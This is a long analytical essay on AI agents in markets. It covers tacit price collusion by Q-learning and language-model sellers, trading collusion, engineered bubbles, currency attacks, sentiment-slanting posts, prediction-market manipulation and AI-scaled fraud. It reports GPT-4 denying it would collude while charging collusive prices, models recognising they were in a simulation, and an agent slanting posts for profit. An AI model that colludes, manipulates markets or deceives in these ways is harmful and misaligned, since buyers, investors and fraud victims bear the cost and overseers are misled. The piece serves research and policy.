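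Until they do, the expected punishment for this kind of scheme is hard to estimate, and a bold trader may treat it as low. It is also not enough for a principal to tell an agent to obey the law. That instruction would have settled little about the conduct in April 2023, which a jury later failed to agree on after three days of deliberation.

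## High prices without an agreement

Telling an agent to obey the law would also do little to stop it from keeping prices high alongside a competitor, because competition law typically punishes sellers for agreeing on a price, and charging a high price is usually legal. *Collusion* here means any conduct by which competitors keep their joint profits above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. Economists have run many experiments on whether software can collude without an agreement.

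### Why high prices rarely last

Two sellers offer the same product. At a high price, they share the customers and earn $5 each per period. If one charges slightly less, she takes all the customers and earns about $10, while her rival earns nothing. If they compete only once, each gains by undercutting the other, so neither charges the high price.

Repeated competition gives the rival a chance to respond. Suppose that after any undercutting, the two sellers compete so hard that neither ever earns anything again. Undercutting then brings in $10 once and nothing afterwards. If a dollar of next period's profit is worth δ dollars today, holding the high price forever is worth

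5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ).

This is at least $10 when δ is at least ½, so holding the price pays if next period's profit counts for at least half as much as this period's.

High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. If four sellers share the same $10, each earns $2.50 and δ has to be at least 0.75. With ten sellers, δ has to be at least 0.9. Slow detection has a similar effect. If the rival takes two periods to react, the undercutter earns $10 twice, and two sellers need a δ of at least about 0.71.

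Software that checks competitors' prices every hour easily meets all these conditions, because profit an hour from now is worth almost as much as profit now. But they only make the high price possible. Selling at cost forever is just as stable, since a seller who expects her rival to do so gains nothing by charging more. To stop selling at cost, both sellers have to arrive at the same high price and expect each other to punish a price cut.

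People rarely keep prices high without talking to each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) notes that experiments on people have extensively documented how important communication is to collusion. In the entry condition, two shopkeepers who never speak have a small *p*, the chance that the attempt works. If they meet to fix a price, *p* rises, but so does the expected punishment, *qF*, because the law punishes such talks. Some people form cartels anyway, but presumably many more decide against it. An agent that could reach the high price just by watching its competitor would get the higher *p* without the added risk of a fine.

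### Learning to price from a table

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Pairs of programs competed in a simulated market, using a simple form of reinforcement learning called *Q-learning*.

A Q-learning program keeps a table in which each row is a situation, here the two prices the sellers charged last period, and each column is a price the program could charge now. Each entry is the program's current estimate of the total profit, with later profit discounted, from charging that price in that situation. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

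After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row).

The number α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Calvano and colleagues used an α of 0.15 and a δ of 0.95. If the old entry is 60, the profit is 5 and the best entry in the next row is 80, the new entry is 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × (5 + 76) = 63.15. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry in its row. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, but less and less often over time.

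The programs started with no information about the market, couldn't communicate, and weren't instructed to collude. They still settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level, which is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Their profits were about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The effect was weaker with three or four firms but still substantial.

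Collusion in this market is perverse. Each unit costs $1 to make, two competing sellers would charge about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. Under the market's demand formula, raising the price from $1.47 to $1.92 costs buyers about $1.70 for every dollar the sellers gain. Nobody receives the other 70 cents, which is lost because some people who would have bought at $1.47 buy nothing.

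Calvano and colleagues also forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as punishment, which they argued distinguishes real collusion from high prices that arise because programs haven't learnt to compete.

One objection is that the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. At one price change a day, 300,000 periods would take more than 800 years, though at one a minute they would take about seven months. Prices started to rise long before the learning was complete. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but this helps only if the program still colludes with a real competitor.

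### Whether the programs punish undercutting

A recent re-examination casts doubt on that last condition. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched the learning off and tested what each program had learnt. Prices were high again, and programs again cut their prices after the researchers forced their partners to undercut them. But in 960 of the pairs, a program also cut its price after the researchers forced its partner to *raise* its own. A seller protecting a cartel has no obvious reason to punish a price increase.

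They then looked for the most profitable way to abandon the high price, given how the partner would react. Undercutting for one period lost money in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the original result. But the best longer plan earned 17.5% more on average than keeping the high price. The programs kept their prices high because they had never tried such a plan, not because their partners' reactions made it unprofitable.

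Swapping partners gave the strongest evidence against the idea that the programs had learned a general collusive strategy. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.67, while programs with new partners averaged 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar collapse in profits after swapping partners, although profits partly recovered with further learning.

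The same high price harms buyers in the simulation whether or not the programs punish undercutting. But it is likely to last longer if they do, because otherwise a newcomer or a competitor with better software could win customers by charging less. A high price without punishment also depends on details of the simulation that a real market may not share. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 200 possible prices instead of 15, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.23. They gave the programs no extra training to fill the much larger table, so part of that fall may come from poorer learning.

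These results don't rule out punishment by Q-learning programs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which the programs would keep prices high through punishment, and others under which they would do so without it. It is also unclear whether firms use such programs at all. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, and cites work in which enough random experimentation removed the collusion.

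### German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) looked for the effect among German petrol stations, including in places where only two stations compete. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had merely predicted demand better, it should also have helped a station that adopted it alone.

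The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted software from changes in how they set prices. They couldn't tell which program a station used or whether it learnt from experience. Stations also choose when to adopt software, so something else about those places might have raised their margins, though the researchers tried to correct for this.

A fixed rule with no learning could have produced the same pattern. Suppose one station's program matches any price cut within five minutes. A competitor who undercuts it gets all the customers for five minutes, then shares them at the lower price for the rest of the day. She soon stops cutting her price. Lee cites Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023), who found that prices rose for all sellers when some could change theirs faster than others.

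Drivers pay more under either explanation. But if simple matching rules raised the margins, the petrol stations are evidence that fast software can weaken competition, and provide little evidence about whether an AI agent would work out how to collude by itself.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, into the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own results, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or reveal that its competitor was a computer. The copies could communicate only through their prices, unlike the models in the vending-machine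 games, which formed their cartels by email.

Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices averaged $1.69 with the reminder about undercutting, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. They were higher with the emphasis on profit, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The reminder added no new information, since models given the profit-focused instructions answered yes every time they were asked whether undercutting sells more. A shopkeeper could therefore raise prices considerably through wording she thought unimportant.

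To investigate why prices were high, the researchers returned to early points in the finished runs and replaced the model's notes. A note about avoiding a price war raised the next price by about four cents, and a note about undercutting lowered it by about as much. This is better evidence than a model's own explanation because it shows that the notes affect the price. But four cents is about 5% of the monopoly markup, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars. Avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

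One result doesn't fit the theory of repeated play well. Fish and colleagues told some models that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. That should lower δ and make undercutting more attractive, but the average price stayed at about $1.69. The instruction didn't say how much more the earlier profit was worth, so a model could have followed it with a δ of 0.99. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that GPT-4 was comparing present and future profits as the theory assumes.

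Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit-focused instructions, and prices averaged $1.79. Profits were a little over 40% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

A careful shopkeeper might ask the model beforehand whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it answered that it wouldn't, because price-fixing is illegal and unethical. If she trusted that answer and used the model, she could charge collusive prices without knowing it. Her *m* and *qF* would both be close to zero, because she neither chose to collude nor spoke to a competitor.

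### Different models in one market

In most of these experiments every seller used the same software, which might make it unusually easy for them to settle on the same price. Lee tested this with four sellers, using eleven combinations of cheap models from four companies. Each combination was run 20 times, for 200 periods each time. With four sellers, the competitive price is about $1.33 and the monopoly price is about $2.05. The index in the table is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits.

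| Sellers | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

Agents evidently don't need to run the same model to collude, since the mixture of Gemini and Claude colluded more than either did alone. Across all the combinations, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The index was close to zero in markets with one of each model, so enough variety may protect buyers. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and stronger models might behave differently.

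Despite their low score, the GPT markets were bad for buyers. Prices there drifted above the monopoly level, so the sellers lost customers and profit. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini markets, where every seller stayed at its opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as stable cooperation. Such pricing is a malfunction like the million-dollar biology book, except that some customers paid the price.

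Punishment was again weak. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude lowered their own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. In the mixed markets, the Gemini sellers, which opened at the highest price, earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced just below them. A seller that undercut by more could have earned much more. If three sellers hold the monopoly price and the fourth drops to $1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises by about 70% until the others respond.

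Instructions that forbid collusion may not prevent it. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on pairs of language models that chose quantities instead of prices. The instruction didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

### Traders who hold back

In a financial market, informed traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two traders learn that a share priced at $100 is really worth $112, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price they pay by $1. If each trades for herself, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to $108, and each makes $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at $106 and each makes $18,000. But if one of them then buys 4,500, she makes $20,250 and the other's profit falls to $13,500. Each is therefore tempted to buy more, just as a shopkeeper is tempted to undercut a rival's high price. When both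 traders resist, the price ends up further from $112, so it is a worse guide to the share's value for everybody else.

Dou and colleagues simulated such a market with Q-learning programs as the informed traders. The other participants were a market maker, long-term investors who didn't react to news, and "noise traders", who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the share's value. The informed programs had access to past prices and values but not to one another's orders. They often earned more than they would have under competition, in two different ways.

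When there was little noise, the programs learnt to punish aggressive trading. A price far from the expected level was a sign that somebody had traded too aggressively, and the others responded by doing the same, which reduced everyone's profits. The programs learnt to expect this, so they held back. The strategy didn't work if other investors kept the price close to the share's true value, because that left too little profit to protect.

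When there was a lot of noise, a price movement revealed little about what the other traders had done, so this kind of punishment couldn't work. The programs still traded cautiously, but this time because of a flaw in how they learnt. Suppose, for simplicity, that cautious trading always earns 6, while aggressive trading either earns 30 or loses 10 with equal probability, for an average of 10. A program that tries aggressive trading and loses 10 may rate it below cautious trading and stop using it, so it never gets the further results that would correct its estimate. A program that earns 30 keeps trading aggressively and does get those results. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and aggressive trading gradually disappears.

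Dou and colleagues call these two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the market became less liquid (it was harder to trade without moving the price) and prices became less informative. Goldstein writes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs didn't collude when noise was moderate. The study is a proof of concept and doesn't estimate how much this would cost investors in a real market.

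All the programs in the simulation used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that real traders might also converge on similar, fairly basic algorithms, because one trader's upgrade would prompt the others to upgrade until hardly any profit remained. This argument seems unconvincing, since the firms racing for shares in London bought faster equipment despite the same prospect. Collusion that depends on poor learning seems particularly vulnerable to upgrades, because a single trader with a better program could profit from the others' caution.

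### From the simulation to the market

Goldstein draws on this study and a companion study of price bubbles to argue that experiments on AI carry over to real markets more readily than experiments on people. He says people may behave differently in a laboratory than in the field, but AI agents don't distinguish between the two.

A Q-learning program can't change its behaviour because an economist is watching, since the rows of its table represent prices and not whether it is being observed. Such experiments are also easy to repeat, and a thousand pairs of programs give a more precise answer than a few dozen students.

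But an experiment's results can also fail to hold in a real market because that market differs from the simulated one. Q-learning programs seem very sensitive to such differences, since an unfamiliar partner or a longer list of prices removed most of the collusion. The program tested may also have little in common with the one that a petrol station bought, whereas students in an experiment are at least human, like the shop managers they stand in for.

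For language models, Goldstein's premise is often false, since several of those in the vending-machine tests recognised that they were in a simulation.

A more convincing experiment would use the software that firms actually run. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose testing a pricing program before its release by freezing it and pairing it with competitors it has not faced before. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, however, so an outside researcher would need their cooperation or a regulator's power to demand a copy.

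## Causing the event that pays

A trader can take a position that pays if some event happens, then help cause it. For example, an owner might insure a warehouse for more than it is worth and then burn it down. *Manipulation* here means acting to change a price or an outcome in order to profit from the change.

Suppose a contract pays $1 million if an event happens, and the event has a 2% chance. A trader buys the contract for its fair price of $20,000, then spends $10,000 on raising the chance to 5%. The contract is now worth $50,000 on average, so her expected gain is $20,000. The seller's expected loss is $30,000. If the event would also cost other people $50 million, their expected loss rises by $1.5 million, which is 75 times her expected gain.

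The event still fails to happen 95% of the time. If a hundred traders each did this with a different event, about five events would happen instead of two, and it would be hard to tell which of the five would have happened anyway.

Spending $10,000 to raise an event's probability by three percentage points is profitable only if the contract pays out more than about $333,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.03). If an AI agent could exert the same influence for $100, a payout of $3,400 would be enough. The lower cost therefore matters most for small bets, which nobody would previously have bothered to influence.

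The pattern isn't always harmful. A founder who owns shares in her company also makes money if the company succeeds, and she works to make that more likely.

### A warning about market stress

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) said that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Stress can be profitable because some firms then have to sell quickly and accept poor prices.

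The Bank of England was describing a scenario, and gave no example of a model doing this. It said that autonomous AI trading models didn't yet appear to be in widespread use. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that the financial system had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could increase rapidly.

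A model trained only on records of past prices would have trouble learning to cause market stress, because recorded prices don't react to its orders. It would have to train in a real market, where crises are rare and mistakes cost money, or in a simulation where other traders respond. A language model might not need this, since its training data probably includes accounts of famous manipulations.

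Simulated agents have learnt to manipulate markets on a smaller scale. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites an experiment by Shearer and colleagues (2022) in which an agent trained to maximise profit learnt to manipulate a financial benchmark. A benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of recent prices, used in other contracts to work out who owes what. The paper also cites Wang and Wellman (2020), who found that a spoofer could adapt to evade better and better detectors, but that its spoofing became less effective as it did so. Detection can therefore reduce the profit from manipulation even when it doesn't catch the manipulator.

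### Inflating a price together

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, who ran the earlier simulation of informed traders holding back, have also studied whether such traders would create a price bubble. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with three main groups. A few informed speculators know what the asset is worth. Trend-followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Arbitrageurs bet against prices that look wrong, but have limited money.

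To see how the speculators can profit, suppose a share has been trading at $100 and they learn that it is worth $110. The price rises by $1 for every 100 shares bought and falls by $1 for every 100 sold. Trend-followers buy 1,000 shares once the price has risen by $20.

If the speculators simply trade on their information, they buy 1,000 shares at an average of $105. The price stops at $110, and they make $5,000. If they inflate the price instead, this happens:

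| Step | Price moves | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 2,000 shares | $100 to $120 | $110 |
| Trend-followers buy 1,000 | $120 to $130 | $125 |
| Speculators sell 2,000 | $130 to $110 | $120 |

The speculators now make $20,000. The extra $15,000 comes from the trend-followers, who paid an average of $125 for shares worth $110. If the trend-followers had not responded, the speculators could have sold their extra shares as the price fell back to $110, but would have made only the original $5,000.

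This strategy is hard to find by simple trial and error. Buying a share worth $110 for $118 looks like a mistake until the trend-followers start buying. Q-learning passes credit for later profit back only one step at a time, so the program has to make the whole sequence of trades by chance often enough to learn it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji added planning, which lets a program anticipate how its trades will change the situation it faces later. According to Goldstein, when the true value rose, the planning programs, unlike the simpler ones, pushed the price above it, then sold until the price returned to the true value.

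The speculators also have to coordinate, and Dou identifies two obstacles. The first is that they might all accept a plan at the start but be tempted to abandon it once the bubble is large. Suppose the example has two speculators with 1,000 shares each. If they sell together at the top, each makes $10,000. If one sells first, she makes $15,000 and leaves the other with $5,000. A speculator who expects this may sell before the trend-followers have bought anything, which would prevent the bubble from forming.

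The second obstacle is that punishment is weak. Colluding shopkeepers can threaten to take away one another's high profits. But if someone bursts a bubble before it grows, there is little profit for the others to take away.

The planning programs overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learnt a more elaborate version of the price-triggered punishment described in the earlier study. They could also profit from the reverse scheme, pushing a price too low and then buying. They converged on these destabilising strategies when trend-following was strong.

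In a related abstract for the Association of Financial Economists' *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026) session, the same three economists report that AI arbitrageurs can also coordinate to correct mispricing. They can steady or destabilise a market, depending on the market, so a regulator can't infer from the presence of AI traders alone that bubbles will become more common.

The result may not hold in real markets, mainly because the trend-followers in the example lose $15,000 every time. Real investors who did that would eventually run out of money or change their strategy. New ones might replace them, since people have chased rising prices for centuries. But the scheme needs them to be numerous and predictable, and human traders may be neither. In slides for a central-banking conference, Goldstein (2026) notes that early theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over AI traders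 in many cases.

Brunnermeier (2026) is more pessimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, arguing that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. If he is right, speculators could still predict trend-followers, who wouldn't recognise a manufactured rise. But the argument is theoretical, and it probably applies less to inflating a price and selling, an old pattern that regulators already look for.

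Joining a bubble is easier than creating one. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) examined the written reasoning of AI agents in experimental markets where the asset had a known value of 14. The agents often knew the price was too high but bought anyway because they expected to sell before it fell. Agents like these could be the trend-followers in someone else's scheme to create a bubble.

This kind of scheme is clearly destabilising. The trading profits and losses cancel out, so whether it is also perverse depends on the harm that false prices do elsewhere. For example, a company might raise money at an inflated share price and build a factory that nobody needs.

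### Attacking a currency

Traders can also bring down a currency by betting against it. Suppose a government promises to hold its exchange rate, and ten traders can each pay $1 million to attack it. If six or more attack, the government gives up and each attacker collects $3 million. A trader who expects at least five others to attack will join them, because she expects to make a $2 million profit. If she expects fewer, she stays out, because she would lose her $1 million. Everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both stable outcomes, so traders can cause a crisis by expecting one.

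In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) had Q-learning programs play a game of this kind, with 1,000 simulated sessions for each version. The programs could settle on attacking even without information about how much a successful attack would pay. Yang contrasts this with an experiment by Kim and Palfrey (2023), in which people who all knew the payoff coordinated on a crisis only 12% of the time.

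When the programs' information was poor, they attacked more readily than people do. Yang attributes this to the programs overestimating how many others would attack, a number people tend to underestimate. Giving each program more accurate private information made it more cautious, so Yang suggests that greater transparency could make crises less likely. Public information made attacks rarer in very uncertain conditions but also harder to predict. The programs sometimes responded to news that had nothing to do with the economy.

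When their private information was accurate, the programs sometimes attacked a currency so readily that they lost money on average. This is a malfunction rather than a way of making money, but a currency collapse does the country the same harm either way.

Yang's programs could only attack or stay out, so the study doesn't show whether an agent with many ways to earn money would choose to cause a crisis. The human comparison also comes from other researchers' experiments, and people in a laboratory presumably get much less practice than a program that plays until its behaviour settles. Even so, the result weakens the idea that traders would rarely attack together without talking.

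### Moving opinion

A trader can influence a price by changing what other people believe. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) built a trading agent that could also post on social media. Each time it acted, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative a post about the company should be. A small language model then wrote the post. Training rewarded the agent only for changes in the value of its portfolio.

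A second trader in the simulation read the posts and bet that the price would follow their mood. The agent learnt to choose moods that increased its profit. The market replayed real orders from Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, but Byrd kept the social media feed offline to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

Neither half of this system had to decide to deceive anyone. The trading half adjusted a number that happened to affect its reward, and the language model wrote in the tone it was given. A person doing both jobs would know she was misleading her readers, and might feel bad about it. Dividing the work this way removes *m* from the entry condition, even if the language model would have refused a direct request to commit fraud.

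Byrd first tested whether the agent could trade profitably without the posts. It made an average of $533 in the hour it had trained on, but only $20 in a later half-hour of the same day. An agent this poor at forecasting might well find it easier to influence other traders than to predict them.

Byrd designed the second trader to follow the mood of the posts, so the agent always had a trader to influence. Real traders might ignore an unknown account, although some small investors trade on what they read in online forums. AI traders can also be misled. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes tests at the University of Liechtenstein of ten trading systems based on language models. All ten made money over 14 months, but small changes to headlines that a human reader would barely have noticed misled all of them. In the worst case, tampering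 with the news about one share on one day reduced a system's total return by about 18 percentage points.

### A borrower paid to default

People have used the same pattern, including in deals negotiated by lawyers. In a *credit default swap*, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. It works like insurance on a loan, except that the buyer doesn't need to have lent any money.

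Hovnanian, an American housebuilder, wanted to refinance its debts. GSO, an investment firm within Blackstone, held default swaps on Hovnanian that reportedly covered more than $300 million. GSO offered Hovnanian cheap loans on condition that it miss an interest payment of just over $1 million. Hovnanian owed the payment to one of its own subsidiaries, which held the bonds, so no outside lender would go unpaid.

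Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May 2018. By then Solus, a hedge fund on the other side of the swaps, had sued, and the US futures regulator had warned that arranging a default might count as manipulation. GSO and Solus settled at the end of May. Hovnanian then paid the interest before its grace period ran out, so the swaps didn't pay out. An earlier deal had succeeded in 2013, when the Spanish gambling company Codere paid some interest two days late as part of a refinancing by GSO, and its default swaps paid out.

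Most of the money in such a deal moves from the people who sold the swaps to the borrower, who gets a cheap loan, and the swap holder, who collects the payout. The greater danger is to the market, because sellers can estimate how likely a housebuilder is to run out of cash but not how likely somebody is to pay it to default. If enough sellers withdraw, ordinary lenders can no longer insure their loans. In 2019 the industry body for these contracts changed its standard terms so that a missed payment generally triggers a payout only if it results from or causes a real decline in the borrower's finances.

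That change does less to stop a lender who prefers a genuine bankruptcy. Suppose a lender is owed $10 million by a struggling company and holds default swaps on $30 million of its debt. A rescue would repay her $9 million. In a bankruptcy the debt would be worth half its face value, so she would get $5 million from the loan and $15 million from the swaps. She would gain $11 million by blocking the rescue, even if bankruptcy destroyed a business worth far more than that to everyone else.

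### Bets on things that one person can change

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people trade contracts on almost any public event. Changing the result of a presidential election would be very expensive, but some of these contracts depend on a single person's choice. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, decided the outcome of such contracts with one sentence at the end of a call with investors, when he read out a list of words. People had bet about $84,000 on whether anyone would say them. Nothing suggests that he had placed a bet himself.

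It can also be easier to change the report of an event than the event. In November 2025, traders on Polymarket were betting on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The bets were to be settled using a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Somebody briefly changed the map to show a Russian advance. The institute said the edit was unauthorised, though this doesn't prove that whoever made it had placed a bet. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at The Times of Israel, wrote that gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he changed his account of a missile strike.

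Another target is the procedure for settling disputes, which Polymarket has often left to a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency. In March 2025, a holder with about a quarter of the votes helped settle a $7 million market as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, when it had not yet done so.

These cases involved people, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent causing an event to win a bet. Automated traders are already common in these markets, however. CNA cites reports that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots, and an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. Most may only be looking for mispriced contracts. But an agent could also search thousands of contracts for the few whose outcome depends on an editable web page or one busy official, even if each is worth too little for a person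 to bother with.

### Insurable interest

Insurers faced this problem centuries ago. People in Britain could once insure ships they had no stake in, and Parliament complained that this had led to the deliberate loss of many vessels. The Marine Insurance Act 1745 banned most such policies, and the Life Assurance Act 1774 extended the principle to people's lives. A buyer must have an *insurable interest*, meaning she would lose something if the event happened, and she generally can't recover more than that loss.

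Suppose a contract pays *B*, the event would cost its holder *L*, and spending *c* raises the chance of the event by Δ*p*. Causing the event pays when

Δ*p* × (*B* − *L*) > *c*.

In the opening example *L* was zero, and the trader gained $20,000. If the event would cost her $400,000, she gains 3% of $600,000, or $18,000, which leaves $8,000 after the $10,000 she spends. If it would cost her the full $1 million, she loses the $10,000. The limit on how much she can recover therefore matters as much as the requirement to have some interest.

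The insurable interest rule has never worked perfectly. The law presumes that a wife has an interest in her husband's life, regardless of how much she cares about him. In the United States, a person who has validly insured his own life can usually sell the policy to a stranger, who then profits if he dies early.

Today the rule would most obviously apply to default swaps. Lawyers generally treat these as outside insurance law, because they pay whether or not the buyer has lost anything. Since November 2012 the European Union has applied a version of the rule to government debt by banning most default swaps whose buyers have no related exposure. A similar rule for company debt would have made the Hovnanian deal much less attractive, and would remove the motive of the lender with $30 million of swaps on a $10 million loan. It would also exclude speculators whose trades help to reveal which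 borrowers are in trouble.

The rule would close most prediction markets, because few of their users have a loss to insure. A narrower version would bar anyone who can influence an outcome from betting on it, as sports leagues do with their players. But almost anyone can try to threaten a journalist, so some contracts are unsuitable no matter who trades them. American law already requires futures exchanges, including Kalshi, to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation.

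Exchanges can also cap the size of a bet. In the opening example, a cap of $300,000 would make it unprofitable to spend $10,000 on influencing the event. Exchanges would have to lower the cap as agents made influence cheaper, and the cap would fail if one principal could spread a large bet across many accounts.

A firm that uses AI agents could apply the idea internally by barring an agent that holds a position from acting on whatever determines its payoff. In Byrd's simulation, the same reward trained both the trades and the mood of the posts. A separate reward for the posts' accuracy would not have rewarded slanting them. Separating the roles wouldn't stop the speculators who inflated a price together, because they moved the price by trading, which a trading agent has to do.

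## Profiting from the weaknesses of customers and counterparties

A swindler who wants thousands of dollars from one person usually has to spend hours talking to them first. A salesman who wants to charge each customer the most they will pay has to get to know them. This work has protected a lot of people, because most of them wouldn't bring in enough money to justify the hours. AI agents can do the work cheaply, for lawful businesses as well as criminals.

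### The cost of a conversation

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how this labour limits online fraud. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that somebody has to keep up, and most people who reply never pay. Answering everyone is profitable only if

share who pay × takings from each > cost of one conversation.

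This is the entry condition with *m* and *qF* set to zero, because Herley assumed that online attackers face a negligible risk of arrest. If a victim pays $2,000 and a conversation costs $40, at least 2% of the people who reply have to pay for the fraud to break even. If an AI agent can hold the conversation for $0.40, the fraudster needs 0.02%, or one person in 5,000.

Herley used the same reasoning to explain why these emails tell such absurd stories. On a website that catalogues them, 51% mentioned Nigeria, although the country's name is a byword for this kind of scam. He argued that the story is useful because it puts off people who would reply, waste the scammer's time and then back out. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

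| | Absurd story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 10,000 |
| People who pay $2,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Profit at $40 a conversation | $16,000 | −$300,000 |
| Profit at $0.40 a conversation | $19,960 | $96,000 |

When conversations are cheap, scammers do better with a plausible story, and the number of victims rises from 10 to 50. Fraud would therefore become harder to recognise even if AI agents were no more persuasive than people. Herley's explanation fits the emails, but so would a simpler one, such as scammers copying each other.

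He also modelled an attacker who makes imperfect guesses about who is likely to pay and approaches only the best prospects. In one example, potential victims fall from one person in 100,000 to one in a million, and actual victims fall about a thousandfold. A factor of 10 comes from there being fewer potential victims, and the other factor of 100 comes from the attacker becoming more selective because failed attempts now use up the profit. In the same model, making each attempt ten times cheaper would reverse that increase in selectivity and multiply the number of victims by about 100.

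Herley suggested using decoys to waste the scammer's time. Suppose 25 of 1,000 people who reply will pay $2,000 each. If each conversation costs the scammer $40, 250 decoys are enough to wipe out the profit. At $0.40 a conversation, it takes 124,000 decoys. The defenders can use cheap agents too, but if their conversations cost the same as the scammer's, they have to spend $49,600 instead of $10,000. A bank that has to reimburse its customers might still think it worthwhile.

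### AI in fraud

*Spear phishing* means sending a fraudulent email tailored to its recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, sent test emails to 101 people and counted how many clicked a link. Generic scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, and emails written by human experts got 54%. An automated system, using 2024 models to research each person and write the email, also got 54%. Human help raised this only to 56%.

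With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a 20-point difference between the experts and the AI. The gap between tailored and generic emails is much more convincing. But the participants had signed up for what they thought was marketing, and had told the researchers where they worked or studied. Getting someone to click a link is also much easier than getting them to hand over money.

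Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Profits without automation may be low, since they also cite an earlier simulation suggesting that phishing paid so badly that only risk-seeking people would do it.

AI has also been tested as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails in a set of 381 messages and flagged no genuine ones. At that rate, about one phishing email in 36 gets through, so if each costs five cents to produce, reaching one inbox costs about $1.80. A fraud that takes $2,000 from one recipient in 100 would still be profitable, since it earns an average of $20 per email delivered, but the same fraud would lose money if it succeeded with only one in 2,000, because it would earn $1.

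Other frauds take weeks of conversation. In *romance-baiting*, a scammer befriends someone online, often as a possible partner, and then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, using trafficked workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did the scripted chatting that comes before the scammer asks for money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate and polish messages.

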